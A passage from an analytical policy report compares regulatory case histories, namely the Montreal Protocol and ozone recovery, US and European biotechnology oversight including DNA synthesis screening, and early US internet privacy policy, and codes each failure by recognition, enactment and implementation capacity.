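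This helps explain why industry changed its position. In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy said it could accept a limit on the growth of CFC production worldwide. Some European officials suspected that the American firm DuPont, the world's largest producer, had secretly developed substitutes and wanted a treaty to create a market for them. Neither Benedick nor Parson found this convincing. DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, and in 1986 it said replacements were about five years away if regulation made them worth selling.

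DuPont's behaviour after the treaty is also hard to reconcile with a secret plan to profit from a ban. Three senators had asked the company to stop making CFCs, and on 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote back that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. On 15 March an international panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over the populated northern latitudes, and that chlorine had caused the Antarctic hole. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. A company with such a plan would hardly have argued against a ban three weeks before this announcement. The sequence suggests that new evidence changed DuPont's mind in 1988, though it reveals less about the company's thinking in 1986.

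From 1985 to 1987, the binding constraint was organised opposition, mainly from European producers and the governments that protected them. Every major producing country had accepted in Vienna that the ozone layer needed protection, and a freeze on a chemical that only a few companies made required little administration. This finding is fairly strong, but the two explanations are linked, because the 1986 assessment improved recognition of the problem and so helped to weaken the opposition. The ozone hole is much more likely to have caused the tightening that came after the treaty than to have caused the treaty itself.

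### Costs, benefits and cheap substitutes

Scott Barrett and Cass Sunstein offer the simpler explanation that the treaty was a good deal for the countries that mattered. Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) and Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) both use the same EPA estimates of the Protocol's effects on the US alone.

| Policy | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US |
| --- | --- | --- |
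| Montreal Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| The same cuts by the US alone | $1,363 billion | $21 billion |

On these figures, the benefits to the US would have been about 65 times its costs even if it had acted alone, and about 170 times under the Montreal Protocol. Sunstein compared this with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for which he cited US costs of $325 billion and benefits of $12 billion. The US refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, although it had led the negotiations on the Montreal Protocol.

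The benefits are mostly skin-cancer deaths avoided over more than a century, so the estimate depends heavily on the value placed on a life and on forecasts of ozone loss, which had recently risen and fallen by a factor of four. Even a tenth of the estimated benefits, though, would exceed the policy's costs. The bigger problem is that the EPA finished the analysis after the Montreal meeting, so it can't have persuaded anyone there. But Benedick reports that the president's Council of Economic Advisers reached a similar conclusion in early 1987, and that this helped defeat opponents inside the administration.

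Industry could replace CFCs at little cost in spray cans in 1978, but in most other uses only after governments had agreed to act. This weakens the argument that ozone was an easy case because substitutes were cheap. HFC-134a, which later replaced CFCs in car air conditioners and refrigerators, was known in 1987, but nobody made it commercially. Electronics manufacturers used a CFC to clean circuit boards, and many of the replacements came from outside the chemical companies. AT&T announced in January 1988 that a solvent derived from citrus peel could do much of this cleaning, and other firms found that they could skip the cleaning step.

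Low costs therefore explain the speed of the later phase-out better than they explain the original agreement. Companies that expected regulation looked for alternatives, and the ones they found weakened the case against stricter rules. In 1986, an opponent could honestly have believed that CFCs would be expensive to replace. But the low-cost argument is partly right, because substitutes did exist and CFCs made up a small share of the producers' business (about 2% of DuPont's revenue). If either had not been true, the opposition would probably have lasted longer.

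### Building the means to carry it out

The Protocol was easy to strengthen. Amendments that add new chemicals need ratification, but the parties can speed up the timetable for chemicals already on the list through an "adjustment", which takes effect automatically. In London in 1990, they agreed to end the use of CFCs in developed countries by 2000 and added ten more CFCs and two solvents to the list. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the CFC deadline forward to 1996.

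Expert panels told the parties to the treaty how fast they could phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. Many members of the technology panel and its committees came from companies that used the chemicals, so they knew which replacements worked. Parson gives these bodies much of the credit for the treaty's success. For example, the halon committee found that recycled stocks of halon, a fire-extinguishing gas, could cover the few uses that had no alternative. In 1992 the parties moved the halon deadline from 2000 to 1994. Few governments had engineers who could have worked this out themselves, but the panels made that expertise available to every party.

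The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out. Parties could not buy controlled chemicals from non-parties or, after a few years, sell to them. Barrett regards this as the treaty's cleverest feature. When such a treaty has few members, a country loses little by staying out and may attract business from those inside. Once most of the market has joined, a country outside loses suppliers and customers, so joining becomes the better choice even if its government doesn't care about ozone. The Protocol now has 198 parties.

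Developing countries needed money as well. The Protocol gave them ten extra years, but China and India refused to join on those terms, and their growth alone could have undone the cuts elsewhere. In response, the parties meeting in London set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra cost of switching. Donors and recipients have equal votes on its executive committee. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

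The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports a total of $4.5 billion for 10,584 projects in 144 countries through June 2026, with 86% of the projects complete. By the end of 2025, donors had pledged $5.14 billion and the Fund had paid out $3.90 billion. The Fund reports eliminating 510,094 tonnes of production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by how much ozone each chemical destroys relative to CFC-11. The $4.5 billion works out to roughly $9,000 per weighted tonne, although some of it went to other gases.

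Much of the work was administrative. The Fund pays for a national ozone unit in each country, usually a small office inside the environment ministry that collects data, drafts regulations and runs the licensing system. It also trains customs officers to identify the chemicals and technicians to handle their replacements. In the formula *S* = *r* × *e* × *c*, the Fund raised two factors. It brought in countries that would not otherwise have agreed to the rules, then paid for the people who would carry them out.

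### Russian factories and smuggled refrigerant

The first serious breach came from Russia, which was not eligible for the Fund because the Protocol classed it as a developed country. In 1995 Russia, Belarus and Ukraine said they could not meet the 1996 deadline. Their economies had collapsed, and some Russian factories had no other product to sell. The parties had set up a non-compliance procedure three years earlier, and its committee recommended that Russia receive international aid if it reported its data and followed a timetable, and that it export only to other former Soviet states also in difficulty. Russia objected but cooperated. The Global Environment Facility, a separate fund, paid for much of the conversion, and a group of donor countries paid to close the CFC factories, which stopped production at the end of 2000.

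This is good evidence that implementation capacity was the binding constraint in Russia from 1996 to 2000. The government had admitted the problem, accepted the law and named what it lacked, and production ended once the money arrived. The evidence is less clear because the export restriction reduced what the factories could earn by continuing production.

Smuggling was a problem in countries that had met the deadline. Millions of American cars still had air conditioners that ran on CFCs, and a federal tax had made legal supplies expensive. Factories in Russia and the developing world were still producing CFCs. Estimates of illegal imports into the US in the mid-1990s ran from 10,000 to 20,000 tonnes a year. Customs officials in Miami reportedly ranked CFCs second only to cocaine among smuggled goods by value. Smugglers often labelled new CFCs as recycled CFCs, which were legal to trade and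 which inspectors could not distinguish from new ones.

In 1997 the parties agreed that every country must license imports and exports, so that officials could compare records between countries. Officials had lacked this legal power and the data that came with it, so this too was a problem of implementation capacity. Smuggling declined in the following years, but it is hard to say how much the licences contributed, because stocks of old equipment were shrinking at the same time.

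### The CFC-11 episode

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped making CFCs for nearly all uses. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was falling only half as fast as before. CFC-11 was mainly used to blow insulating foam. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes (plus or minus 5,000), or 25%, after 2012. Old fridges and foam leak CFC-11, but those leaks should have been shrinking, so someone was probably making it again.

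The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found a likely source within weeks. Eighteen foam manufacturers in ten Chinese provinces admitted to its investigators that they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternative. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace part of the rise to eastern China, mostly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, give or take 3,000, which accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. No station was close enough to show whether the rest came from elsewhere in China or from another country.

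China inspected foam factories and closed illegal production sites. In 2021 Montzka and colleagues reported that annual global emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes (±6,000) between 2018 and 2019. Sunyoung Park and colleagues estimated that eastern China accounted for about 10,000 tonnes of that fall. Global emissions were roughly back to their level before the rise.

The available information changed during this episode, but the law did not, and China already had inspectors who could shut a factory. The failure from 2012 to 2018 was therefore one of implementation capacity, specifically of monitoring data. The speed of the response after publication makes this a fairly strong finding. Local officials may well have known about the emissions and looked away, but they stopped looking away once the emissions were public.

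### Recovery, and what limits the treaty now

By November 2026 countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. The amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since around 2000, relative to the level before the hole appeared. If current policies stay in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 scientific assessment cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025).

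A newer assessment is about to replace those dates. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), the executive summary of the 2026 edition has been published and the full report is due at the end of the year. Some recent work suggests a slower recovery. The Protocol exempts feedstocks, which are chemicals that factories use up as ingredients, on the assumption that only 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, conclude that these emissions are slowing the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstocks and space debris together could delay it by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

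The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, and the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the difference to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. The 2026 hole averaged 9.6 million square miles, and it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

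Monitoring is still a weak point. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing. Scientists' observations also differ from countries' reports for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the Protocol has covered since the 2016 Kigali Amendment, and the gap is unexplained. The Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Fund set aside $9.25 million for three pilot monitoring projects and $1.8 million to keep three existing stations running.

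These are small sums, and money may not be the main obstacle. When the parties met in Kigali in November 2026, they could not agree on how new stations should operate. EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) says possible host countries worried about legal liability and control of their data. The parties also failed to agree on further measures against illegal trade. A shortage of monitoring stations is a lack of capacity, but here governments would have to agree before they could fix it.

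At the same meeting, the parties gave the Multilateral Fund $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $335 million was left over from earlier years. The treaty's technology panel had estimated the need at between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion, so the Fund will have roughly half of the panel's estimate, at best. Many delegates called this a shortage, but the US and Australia had argued in July that the previous round gave developing countries far more than they needed, and the large unspent balance supports their argument. Unspent money can also mean that small ozone units have too few people to prepare and run projects, in which case a larger fund would not help much. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all parties met their first targets for HFCs, the gases that replaced CFCs, so any shortage has not yet done visible harm.

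Enforcement against governments has become a little tougher. In November 2025 the parties suspended North Korea's right to trade in HCFCs, a transitional substitute for CFCs, the first time they had used that sanction. But the same meeting postponed a decision on feedstocks, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). The treaty exempts feedstocks, so inspection cannot stop the emissions it allows from them, and the constraint is enactment. Chemical manufacturers have an interest in keeping the exemption. But unless someone can show that they or a government acting for them blocked the decision, this counts under the coding rules as a case of weak political will or a crowded agenda.

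## Biotechnology since 1974

The scientists doing genetic engineering were the first to warn about it, before it had hurt anyone. US officials have since had to oversee altered bacteria in laboratories, altered crops in fields, altered viruses in patients, and custom-made DNA sold online. They accepted fairly early that each was a matter for government, but the rules followed at very different speeds.

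| Episode | Officials accept that government should act | First binding federal rule | First notable enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA | October 1974, when the National Institutes of Health (NIH) sets up an advisory committee | June 1976 | 1981, when a researcher loses NIH grants |
| Genetically modified crops | June 1986 | June 1987 | December 2002, when a company pays a fine for letting drug-producing maize mix with soybeans |
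| Gene therapy | 1983, when the NIH committee starts work on standards | By September 1990, when the first approved treatment begins | January 2000, when regulators halt trials at the University of Pennsylvania |
| Synthetic DNA orders | June 2007 | September 2024, rescinded in May 2025 and replaced in November 2026 | None yet |

### Recombinant DNA: success, luck or a small risk?

In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Berg planned to put the combination into living *E. coli* next. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a study of whether the episode is a useful precedent for AI, he dropped the plan after another biologist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns. A year later, new methods made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg published a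 letter asking biologists to suspend some of these experiments until they had assessed the risks. The committee worried about bacteria that might cause cancer or resist antibiotics. Some biologists disagreed with the request, but all complied.

In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, California, with lawyers, officials and journalists present. They recommended that the research go ahead under safeguards matched to the estimated danger. The NIH, the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on their proposals in June 1976. Riskier experiments required better-sealed laboratories, and many required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside one. The NIH did not need a new law or inspectors to enforce them, because it could withdraw its grants. In 1981 it withdrew grants from Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had tried gene therapy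 on two patients abroad without his university's approval.

Some cities thought the guidelines were too weak. On the evening the NIH announced them, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, held a hearing on the research. A citizens' board then met twice a week through the autumn, facing a complete ban on the research if it could not agree on rules. The city's ordinance of February 1977 called for a biohazards committee and regular laboratory inspections, which went beyond the federal requirements. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, uses this history to argue that the scientists' self-policing was only a small part of how the US came to govern the research. That is fair for Cambridge and a few other university towns, but the local boards started from guidelines that scientists had largely written.

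The guidelines were binding only on researchers with NIH funding, and companies followed them voluntarily. In 1977 and 1978 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on the subject, many of which would have closed this gap. The best known, from Senator Edward Kennedy, would have created a federal commission to license and inspect laboratories. None became law. Universities and scientific societies lobbied against strict controls, with new evidence to support their case. A meeting of specialists at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not be turned into an epidemic germ. Stanley Cohen of Stanford reported that bacteria could join foreign DNA to their own inside the cell, which suggested that similar recombination had long occurred in nature. Kennedy cited Cohen's work when he withdrew support for his own bill that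 autumn.

The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that scientists presented this evidence to Congress as firmer than it was. Under the coding rules, organised opposition and the shrinking estimate of risk therefore count as separate causes of the bills' failure. They reinforced each other because the lobbyists also supplied the evidence.

The NIH relaxed its guidelines in January 1979 and several times afterwards, and by 2015 they placed few constraints on the research. The results of this relaxation are the best evidence of how large the danger had been. Laboratories went on to do vast numbers of these experiments under light controls, and no known epidemic resulted. If the original fears had been right, relaxing the rules should have led to accidents. Grace notes that biologists already knew one reason the risk was low, which is that mutant organisms are unusually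 feeble, though they did not yet know how often DNA moves between species in nature.

There is therefore little reason to credit the guidelines with preventing a disaster. They would also have been unreliable protection against a serious danger. In 1977 a University of California team working on the insulin gene used a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified, and the public learned of it from *Science* magazine months later. Still, the decision to pause was sensible given what people knew in 1974. It somewhat delayed a few kinds of experiment, and Berg has said that the better laboratory safety it encouraged was among its most important results. There is strong evidence that problem recognition was early. Implementation capacity was adequate for a risk that turned out to be small, but it is unknown whether the same arrangements could have contained a serious hazard, so Asilomar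 is weak evidence that scientists can safely regulate themselves.

### Genetically modified crops in the United States

By the mid-1980s, companies wanted to plant engineered crops outdoors. The White House's Coordinated Framework of June 1986 divided regulation among three agencies under existing laws. The Agriculture Department would guard against plant pests, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would regulate pesticides, including those that a plant makes in its own tissue, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would oversee food safety. The framework rested on the view that engineered products posed the same kinds of risk as other products, so Congress did not need to pass a new law. Relying on existing laws made the framework quick to set up, but it left each agency with powers that were not designed for engineered products.

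StarLink maize exposed a weak point in US biotechnology regulation. The plant made an insecticidal protein, Cry9C, that broke down slowly during digestion, as some food allergens do. In 1998 the EPA therefore approved StarLink only for animal feed and industrial use. The manufacturer, Aventis, was supposed to ensure that farmers kept the crop separate. In September 2000 a coalition of campaign groups announced that a laboratory had found StarLink DNA in taco shells sold in supermarkets. Food companies recalled about 300 products, although StarLink covered less than 1% of US maize acreage. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention investigated 28 people who reported reactions after eating maize products and found no evidence that they were allergic to Cry9C.

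The EPA had recognised the possible danger and written a rule about it, so a lack of recognition cannot explain what went wrong. The rule was close to unenforceable because grain elevators mix maize from many farms and no agency was testing food for Cry9C. As with the illegal CFC-11, a campaign group supplied the data that regulators lacked. Sometimes the easiest way to close a gap in capacity is to write a rule that takes less capacity to enforce. The EPA did this, without hiring inspectors, when it decided that it would no longer approve a crop for feed unless people could safely eat it too.

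Field trials had a similar problem. In December 2005 the Agriculture Department's inspector general reported that the department lacked basic information about approved test sites, including where some were and what happened to the crops afterwards. Two large harvests of plants engineered to make drugs had sat in storage for over a year without the department's knowledge. *Genetically Engineered Crops*, a 2008 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted six known unauthorised releases into food, feed or crops meant for them. The Agriculture Department and the EPA had the authority to inspect test fields, but the GAO found that the companies themselves had detected most violations. In one of the six releases, an experimental rice made by Bayer turned up in the commercial supply in 2006. The Agriculture Department investigated for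 fourteen months and could not establish how it had got there.

None of the six releases is known to have harmed anyone's health, but they cost farmers money because foreign buyers rejected the crops. Bayer later agreed to pay US rice growers up to $750 million. The agencies therefore failed to control economic damage, and their good record on health may be partly due to the harmlessness of the crops that escaped.

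The department also struggled to modernise its regulations. It proposed a new rule in October 2008, withdrew it in 2015, proposed another in 2017, withdrew that too, and finished a third version in May 2020. The final rule came nearly twelve years after the first proposal, compared with an average of about ten months in Bednar's data. It exempted many plants that breeders could in principle have produced conventionally, and it let developers decide whether their own plants qualified. In December 2024 a federal judge in California struck down the rule, holding that the department had not adequately justified the exemptions, and the older regulations came back into force.

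The inspection failures are a fairly strong case of limited implementation capacity, because the audits found that site locations, reports on what happened to harvests, and tests for escaped genes were missing. The slow rulemaking is harder to classify. Developers thought parts of the 2008 proposal were too burdensome, environmental groups thought it was too weak, and two administrations in turn gave up on a draft. That looks more like weak political will in the face of opposition from both sides than a shortage of people who could write a rule, but the evidence is only suggestive.

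### Europe's halt on crop approvals

The European Union approved no new genetically modified crop between October 1998 and May 2004. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and on tracing modified products through the supply chain. No law imposed the halt, but their votes, with those of sympathetic governments, were enough to stop approvals.

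Critics of precautionary regulation use this episode to argue that officials can recognize a problem before the evidence supports it, so getting them to worry is not always an improvement. They have a good case. The EU's own scientific committees had already assessed many of the blocked crops and found no reason to refuse them. In 2001 the European Commission published a review of 81 research projects, carried out over fifteen years by more than 400 teams, which found no risks to health or the environment beyond those of conventional plant breeding. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel, ruling on complaints from the US, Canada and Argentina, found that the halt had caused "undue delay" and that bans in six member states did not rest on a proper risk assessment. The panel did not rule on whether the crops were safe, but later evidence has mostly supported the scientific committees. The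 US National Academies concluded in 2016 that engineered crops on the market were no riskier to eat than conventional ones.

The halt can be defended on more than health grounds. Europeans had learned in 1996 that "mad cow disease" could probably infect people, after years of official assurances that beef was safe, and many no longer trusted such assurances. Governments that blocked approvals were responding to this loss of trust. StarLink's appearance in American taco shells during the halt supported the demand for traceability, because US regulators had no reliable way to follow an engineered crop once it left the farm. The EU's labelling and traceability rules took full effect in April 2004, and the first approval came a month later.

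The halt was an overreaction to the health risk but a defensible, if slow, way to get rules on labelling. As a health measure it was probably a regulatory failure, since it seems to have done more harm than it prevented. It shows that problem recognition can be mistaken, so a higher *r* in the formula *S* = *r* × *e* × *c* is an improvement only when the problem officials recognise is real.

The officials who regulated recombinant DNA in the United States and those who regulated engineered crops in Europe both began by overestimating a risk. The NIH could loosen its guidelines by administrative decision and started to do so within three years. In Europe, each approval needed the votes of governments that had promised their voters to withhold them, so new evidence had little effect. Even after 2004, few engineered crops reached European fields. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques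 for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) reports that Parliament adopted rules in June 2026 giving easier access to plants made with newer techniques such as gene editing. An early rule does less damage if somebody has the power to relax it when the danger proves smaller than expected.

### Jesse Gelsinger and the missing reports

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had a mild form of a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. He controlled it with drugs and a strict diet. On 13 September 1999, doctors at the University of Pennsylvania infused an altered cold virus into his liver in a trial testing whether such a virus could safely carry a working gene to patients. His immune system reacted violently, and he died four days later.

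FDA inspectors found that earlier patients in the trial had suffered liver reactions serious enough that the researchers should have stopped and consulted the agency. The researchers had also treated Gelsinger although his ammonia level was above the trial's limit, and his consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after receiving a similar virus at higher doses. The university disputed some of these findings. In January 2000 the FDA halted the university's gene therapy trials.

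The NIH then asked researchers running other trials with the same type of virus for any serious adverse events they had not reported. It ended up with 691 reports, of which researchers had submitted only 39, or about 6%, on time. Many of the patients were already very ill, so gene therapy did not necessarily cause these events. But NIH rules required researchers to report serious events whatever the cause, so that reviewers could spot a pattern across trials. The FDA had separate reporting rules and kept what it received confidential, so a report to one agency did not necessarily reach the other.

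Officials had recognised the danger by 1995, when some members of the NIH advisory committee reviewing the Pennsylvania trial questioned whether it was right to expose fairly healthy volunteers to this virus. The reporting rule was also in place, but the NIH did not routinely check whether researchers obeyed it. Its oversight had also weakened in 1997, when the agency removed the committee's power to approve or reject trials, arguing that this duplicated the FDA's work. Nothing suggests that anyone made that change to hide adverse events, so it does not count as deliberate weakening.

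The missing reports arrived within months once the NIH asked for them, with no change in the rules. This is good evidence that the failure was in enforcement, and it shows that the failure would have been easy to prevent. Researchers already had the data in their files, and a letter was enough to get most of it. The more basic problem was that nobody at the agency had made it their job to look, though a larger budget might have helped. The case shows a lack of implementation capacity, specifically of data, probably caused by inattention inside the agency.

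Enforcement did improve. In 2004 the NIH and the FDA opened a shared database of gene therapy trials and adverse events. In 2005 the University of Pennsylvania and a hospital involved in the trial each agreed to pay the government a little over $500,000, and the lead researcher, James Wilson, accepted restrictions on his clinical work that lasted until 2010. The NIH dropped its separate review and reporting system in 2019, leaving the FDA in charge.

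### Two decades of voluntary DNA screening

Laboratories can order genes from companies that build them chemically and ship them. In 2002 scientists in New York assembled a working poliovirus from DNA fragments they had ordered, using published data. In June 2006 a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to buy a short piece of smallpox DNA, which arrived at a London house. The obvious safeguard is for suppliers to compare each order with the genes of known pathogens and to check who the customer is.

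Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace nucleic acid screening to industry practices in the early 2000s. In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended mandatory common standards and a requirement that federally funded researchers use suppliers that met them. An interagency group formed in June 2007 chose voluntary guidance instead, partly because it would not require the government to build a regulatory system. The health department published that guidance in 2010, the first of its kind from any national government according to *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. A review in 2018 lapsed before it had properly begun, and the department did not revise the guidance until October 2023.

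Lack of recognition was therefore not the obstacle, at least after 2007, and organised opposition is not a convincing explanation either. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) finds that suppliers have broadly supported making screening a legal requirement. Suppliers have a commercial reason to support it, because a company that pays experts to examine suspicious orders can lose business to one that doesn't. An industry group helped stop a Maryland screening bill in 2021, but it argued that the matter needed a federal rule.

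A lack of means explains more of the delay, particularly in the early years. In 2006 scientists did not agree on which sequences were dangerous, and in 2010 the National Academies concluded that nobody could yet predict from a sequence alone whether it would cause disease. That ruled out a complete list, but companies could still screen for known pathogens, as many already did, and the government could make such screening a condition of federal grants. The J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, pointed out in a 2015 report that federal grantees made up so much of the market that this condition would push most companies to comply. The NIH had attached safety conditions to its grants in 1976, but the government did not try this for screening until 2024. Weak political will or a crowded agenda best explains the delay from 2010 to 2023, though this finding is tentative because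 it rests mainly on the weakness of the alternatives.

Screening was a low priority partly because many experts thought the risk was modest. Some still do. Epstein and colleagues describe a view that screening requirements are largely for show, since universities already supervise the researchers who use the DNA, and skill matters more than access to sequences. Others point to tests of the voluntary system. In 2024 researchers at MIT reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had sold them disguised fragments from which a skilled biologist could have rebuilt the 1918 influenza virus. The suppliers' trade body objected that the companies had known the orders came from well-regarded MIT laboratories and had been right to trust them. The objection is partly fair as a defence of customer checks, but screening that only works on undisguised sequences is of limited use. In October 2025 a team that included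 Microsoft scientists showed that AI could redesign proteins so that some screening software missed them, although a software patch then caught all but 3%.

Official interest grew quickly after 2022. Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and eighteen from 2022 to early 2026, and they argue that Kingdon's three streams had come together. Their count is a better measure of attention than of regulation, since most of the eighteen are reports, letters, strategies and bills. The only binding measure was a White House framework of September 2024, which required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that said they screened. Its first stage was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump rescinded the framework and ordered a stronger replacement within 90 days.

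The replacement for the 2024 framework came out on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late, and will take full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security group, sets out the terms. Suppliers to federally funded life scientists must verify their customers and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. They must use software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked, whereas the 2024 framework relied on suppliers' own assurances. Desktop machines that print DNA must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from federal grants for up to five years.

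Anyone spending private money can still buy from a supplier that does no screening. The NIH guidelines of 1976 also failed to cover privately funded work, and this gap matters more now because private laboratories do an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Only Congress can close the gap securely. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would require the Commerce Department to write rules for all suppliers. Neither this bill nor a similar one in the House had passed by mid-November.

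NIST may also lack the capacity to carry out the new policy. It must set the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screeners, but these duties are "subject to the availability of funding". Wang Fang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, summarises a report in *Science* in which the Stanford biologist Drew Endy doubts that NIST will have the money for so much work in so little time. NIST and the Department of Homeland Security were already supposed to produce specifications and tests under President Biden's 2023 order on AI, but had not finished them when Trump cancelled the order fifteen months later. Kevin Esvelt of MIT adds that a buyer could split a dangerous sequence into pieces shorter than 50 units and order them from different companies. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy does not cover desktop machines already in use.

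Britain still relies on the voluntary guidance on screening synthetic DNA that it issued in October 2024. In a report to Parliament, the UK government said that wider access to synthetic DNA "may present a small increase in biosecurity risk". Ministers seem to have become more worried since. According to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), by August they were considering a law to make screening compulsory.

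The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, published in December 2025, goes further than either country. It would require screening of every order, whoever pays, with fines of up to 5% of a company's annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027. In June 2026 health ministers agreed on a companion directive, but Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) describes it as dealing with modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs. Until the Act passes, the EU has no common screening requirement. If it passes, the member states would have to enforce it and audit the suppliers themselves.

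## Internet privacy in the United States and Europe

By the late 1990s a commercial website could record who its visitors were and what they looked at, and sell the records to other companies. Officials in Washington and Brussels came to see this as a problem for government. The European Union passed a general data protection directive in 1995 and replaced it in 2016 with the stricter General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The US Congress passed a law to protect children's privacy online in 1998 but has never passed a general privacy law.

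| Stage | US law for children | US general law | GDPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officials accept that government should act | June 1998 | May 2000 | By January 2012 |
| First formal proposal | July 1998 | April 1999 | January 2012 |
| Law passes | October 1998 | Not yet | April 2016 |
| Rules take effect | April 2000 | – | May 2018 |
| First notable penalty | April 2001 | – | January 2019 |

### Two surveys and a divided commission

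In March 1998, 40 employees of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, spent two weeks searching more than 1,400 websites. They noted whether each site collected personal information and whether it told visitors what it did with that information. The FTC found that 92% of the 674 sites in the general commercial sample collected personal information. Only 14% gave any notice of their information practices, and about 2% had a comprehensive privacy policy.

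All five commissioners backed the resulting report, which asked Congress for a law to protect children. For adults, the FTC hoped the industry would regulate itself. Some members of Congress were also willing to wait. Representative Billy Tauzin, who chaired a House subcommittee on consumer protection, told companies to write their own guidelines or "run the risk that Congress will do it for you", according to Minnesota Daily's *Internet privacy rights*. Two senators introduced a general privacy bill in April 1999, but that July a majority of the commissioners still thought a law was premature.

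The FTC surveyed websites again in early 2000 and judged them against four principles. Sites should tell visitors what data they collect (notice), let them refuse further uses of it (choice), let them see and correct it (access), and protect it (security).

| Share of sites that | Random sample of 335 busy sites | 91 of the 100 busiest sites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collected identifying information | 97% | 99% |
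| Posted at least one privacy disclosure | 88% | 100% |
| Met the notice and choice standards | 41% | 60% |
| Met all four principles, at least in part | 20% | 42% |
| Displayed a seal from a self-regulatory programme | 8% | 45% |

Most sites now posted something about privacy, but few offered much protection. An academic survey had found a year earlier that 10% of sites touched on all four principles, so self-regulation was making progress, though slowly. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) concluded that self-regulation was not enough and asked Congress to require consumer websites to follow all four principles. The agency also explained that it could act against a site that broke a promise about privacy, but generally could not require a site to make one. A company that promised nothing therefore ran less legal risk than a company with a detailed policy.

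The vote was 3–2, but four of the five commissioners wanted some kind of privacy law. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and defended self-regulation. The other dissenter, Leary (2000), disagreed only in part. In *The Federal Trade Commission's May 2000 Report To Congress on Online Privacy*, he thought that a law requiring better disclosures would benefit both companies and customers.

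Nextgov's *FTC, senator seek online privacy rules* (2000) quotes Ronald Plesser, a lawyer for e-commerce companies, who thought the survey was "way off base". Most members of the Senate Commerce Committee, however, seemed interested in at least a law on notices, according to FindLaw's *FTC Reverses Course, Recommends Comprehensive Privacy Legislation; Senate Committee Expresses Interest*.

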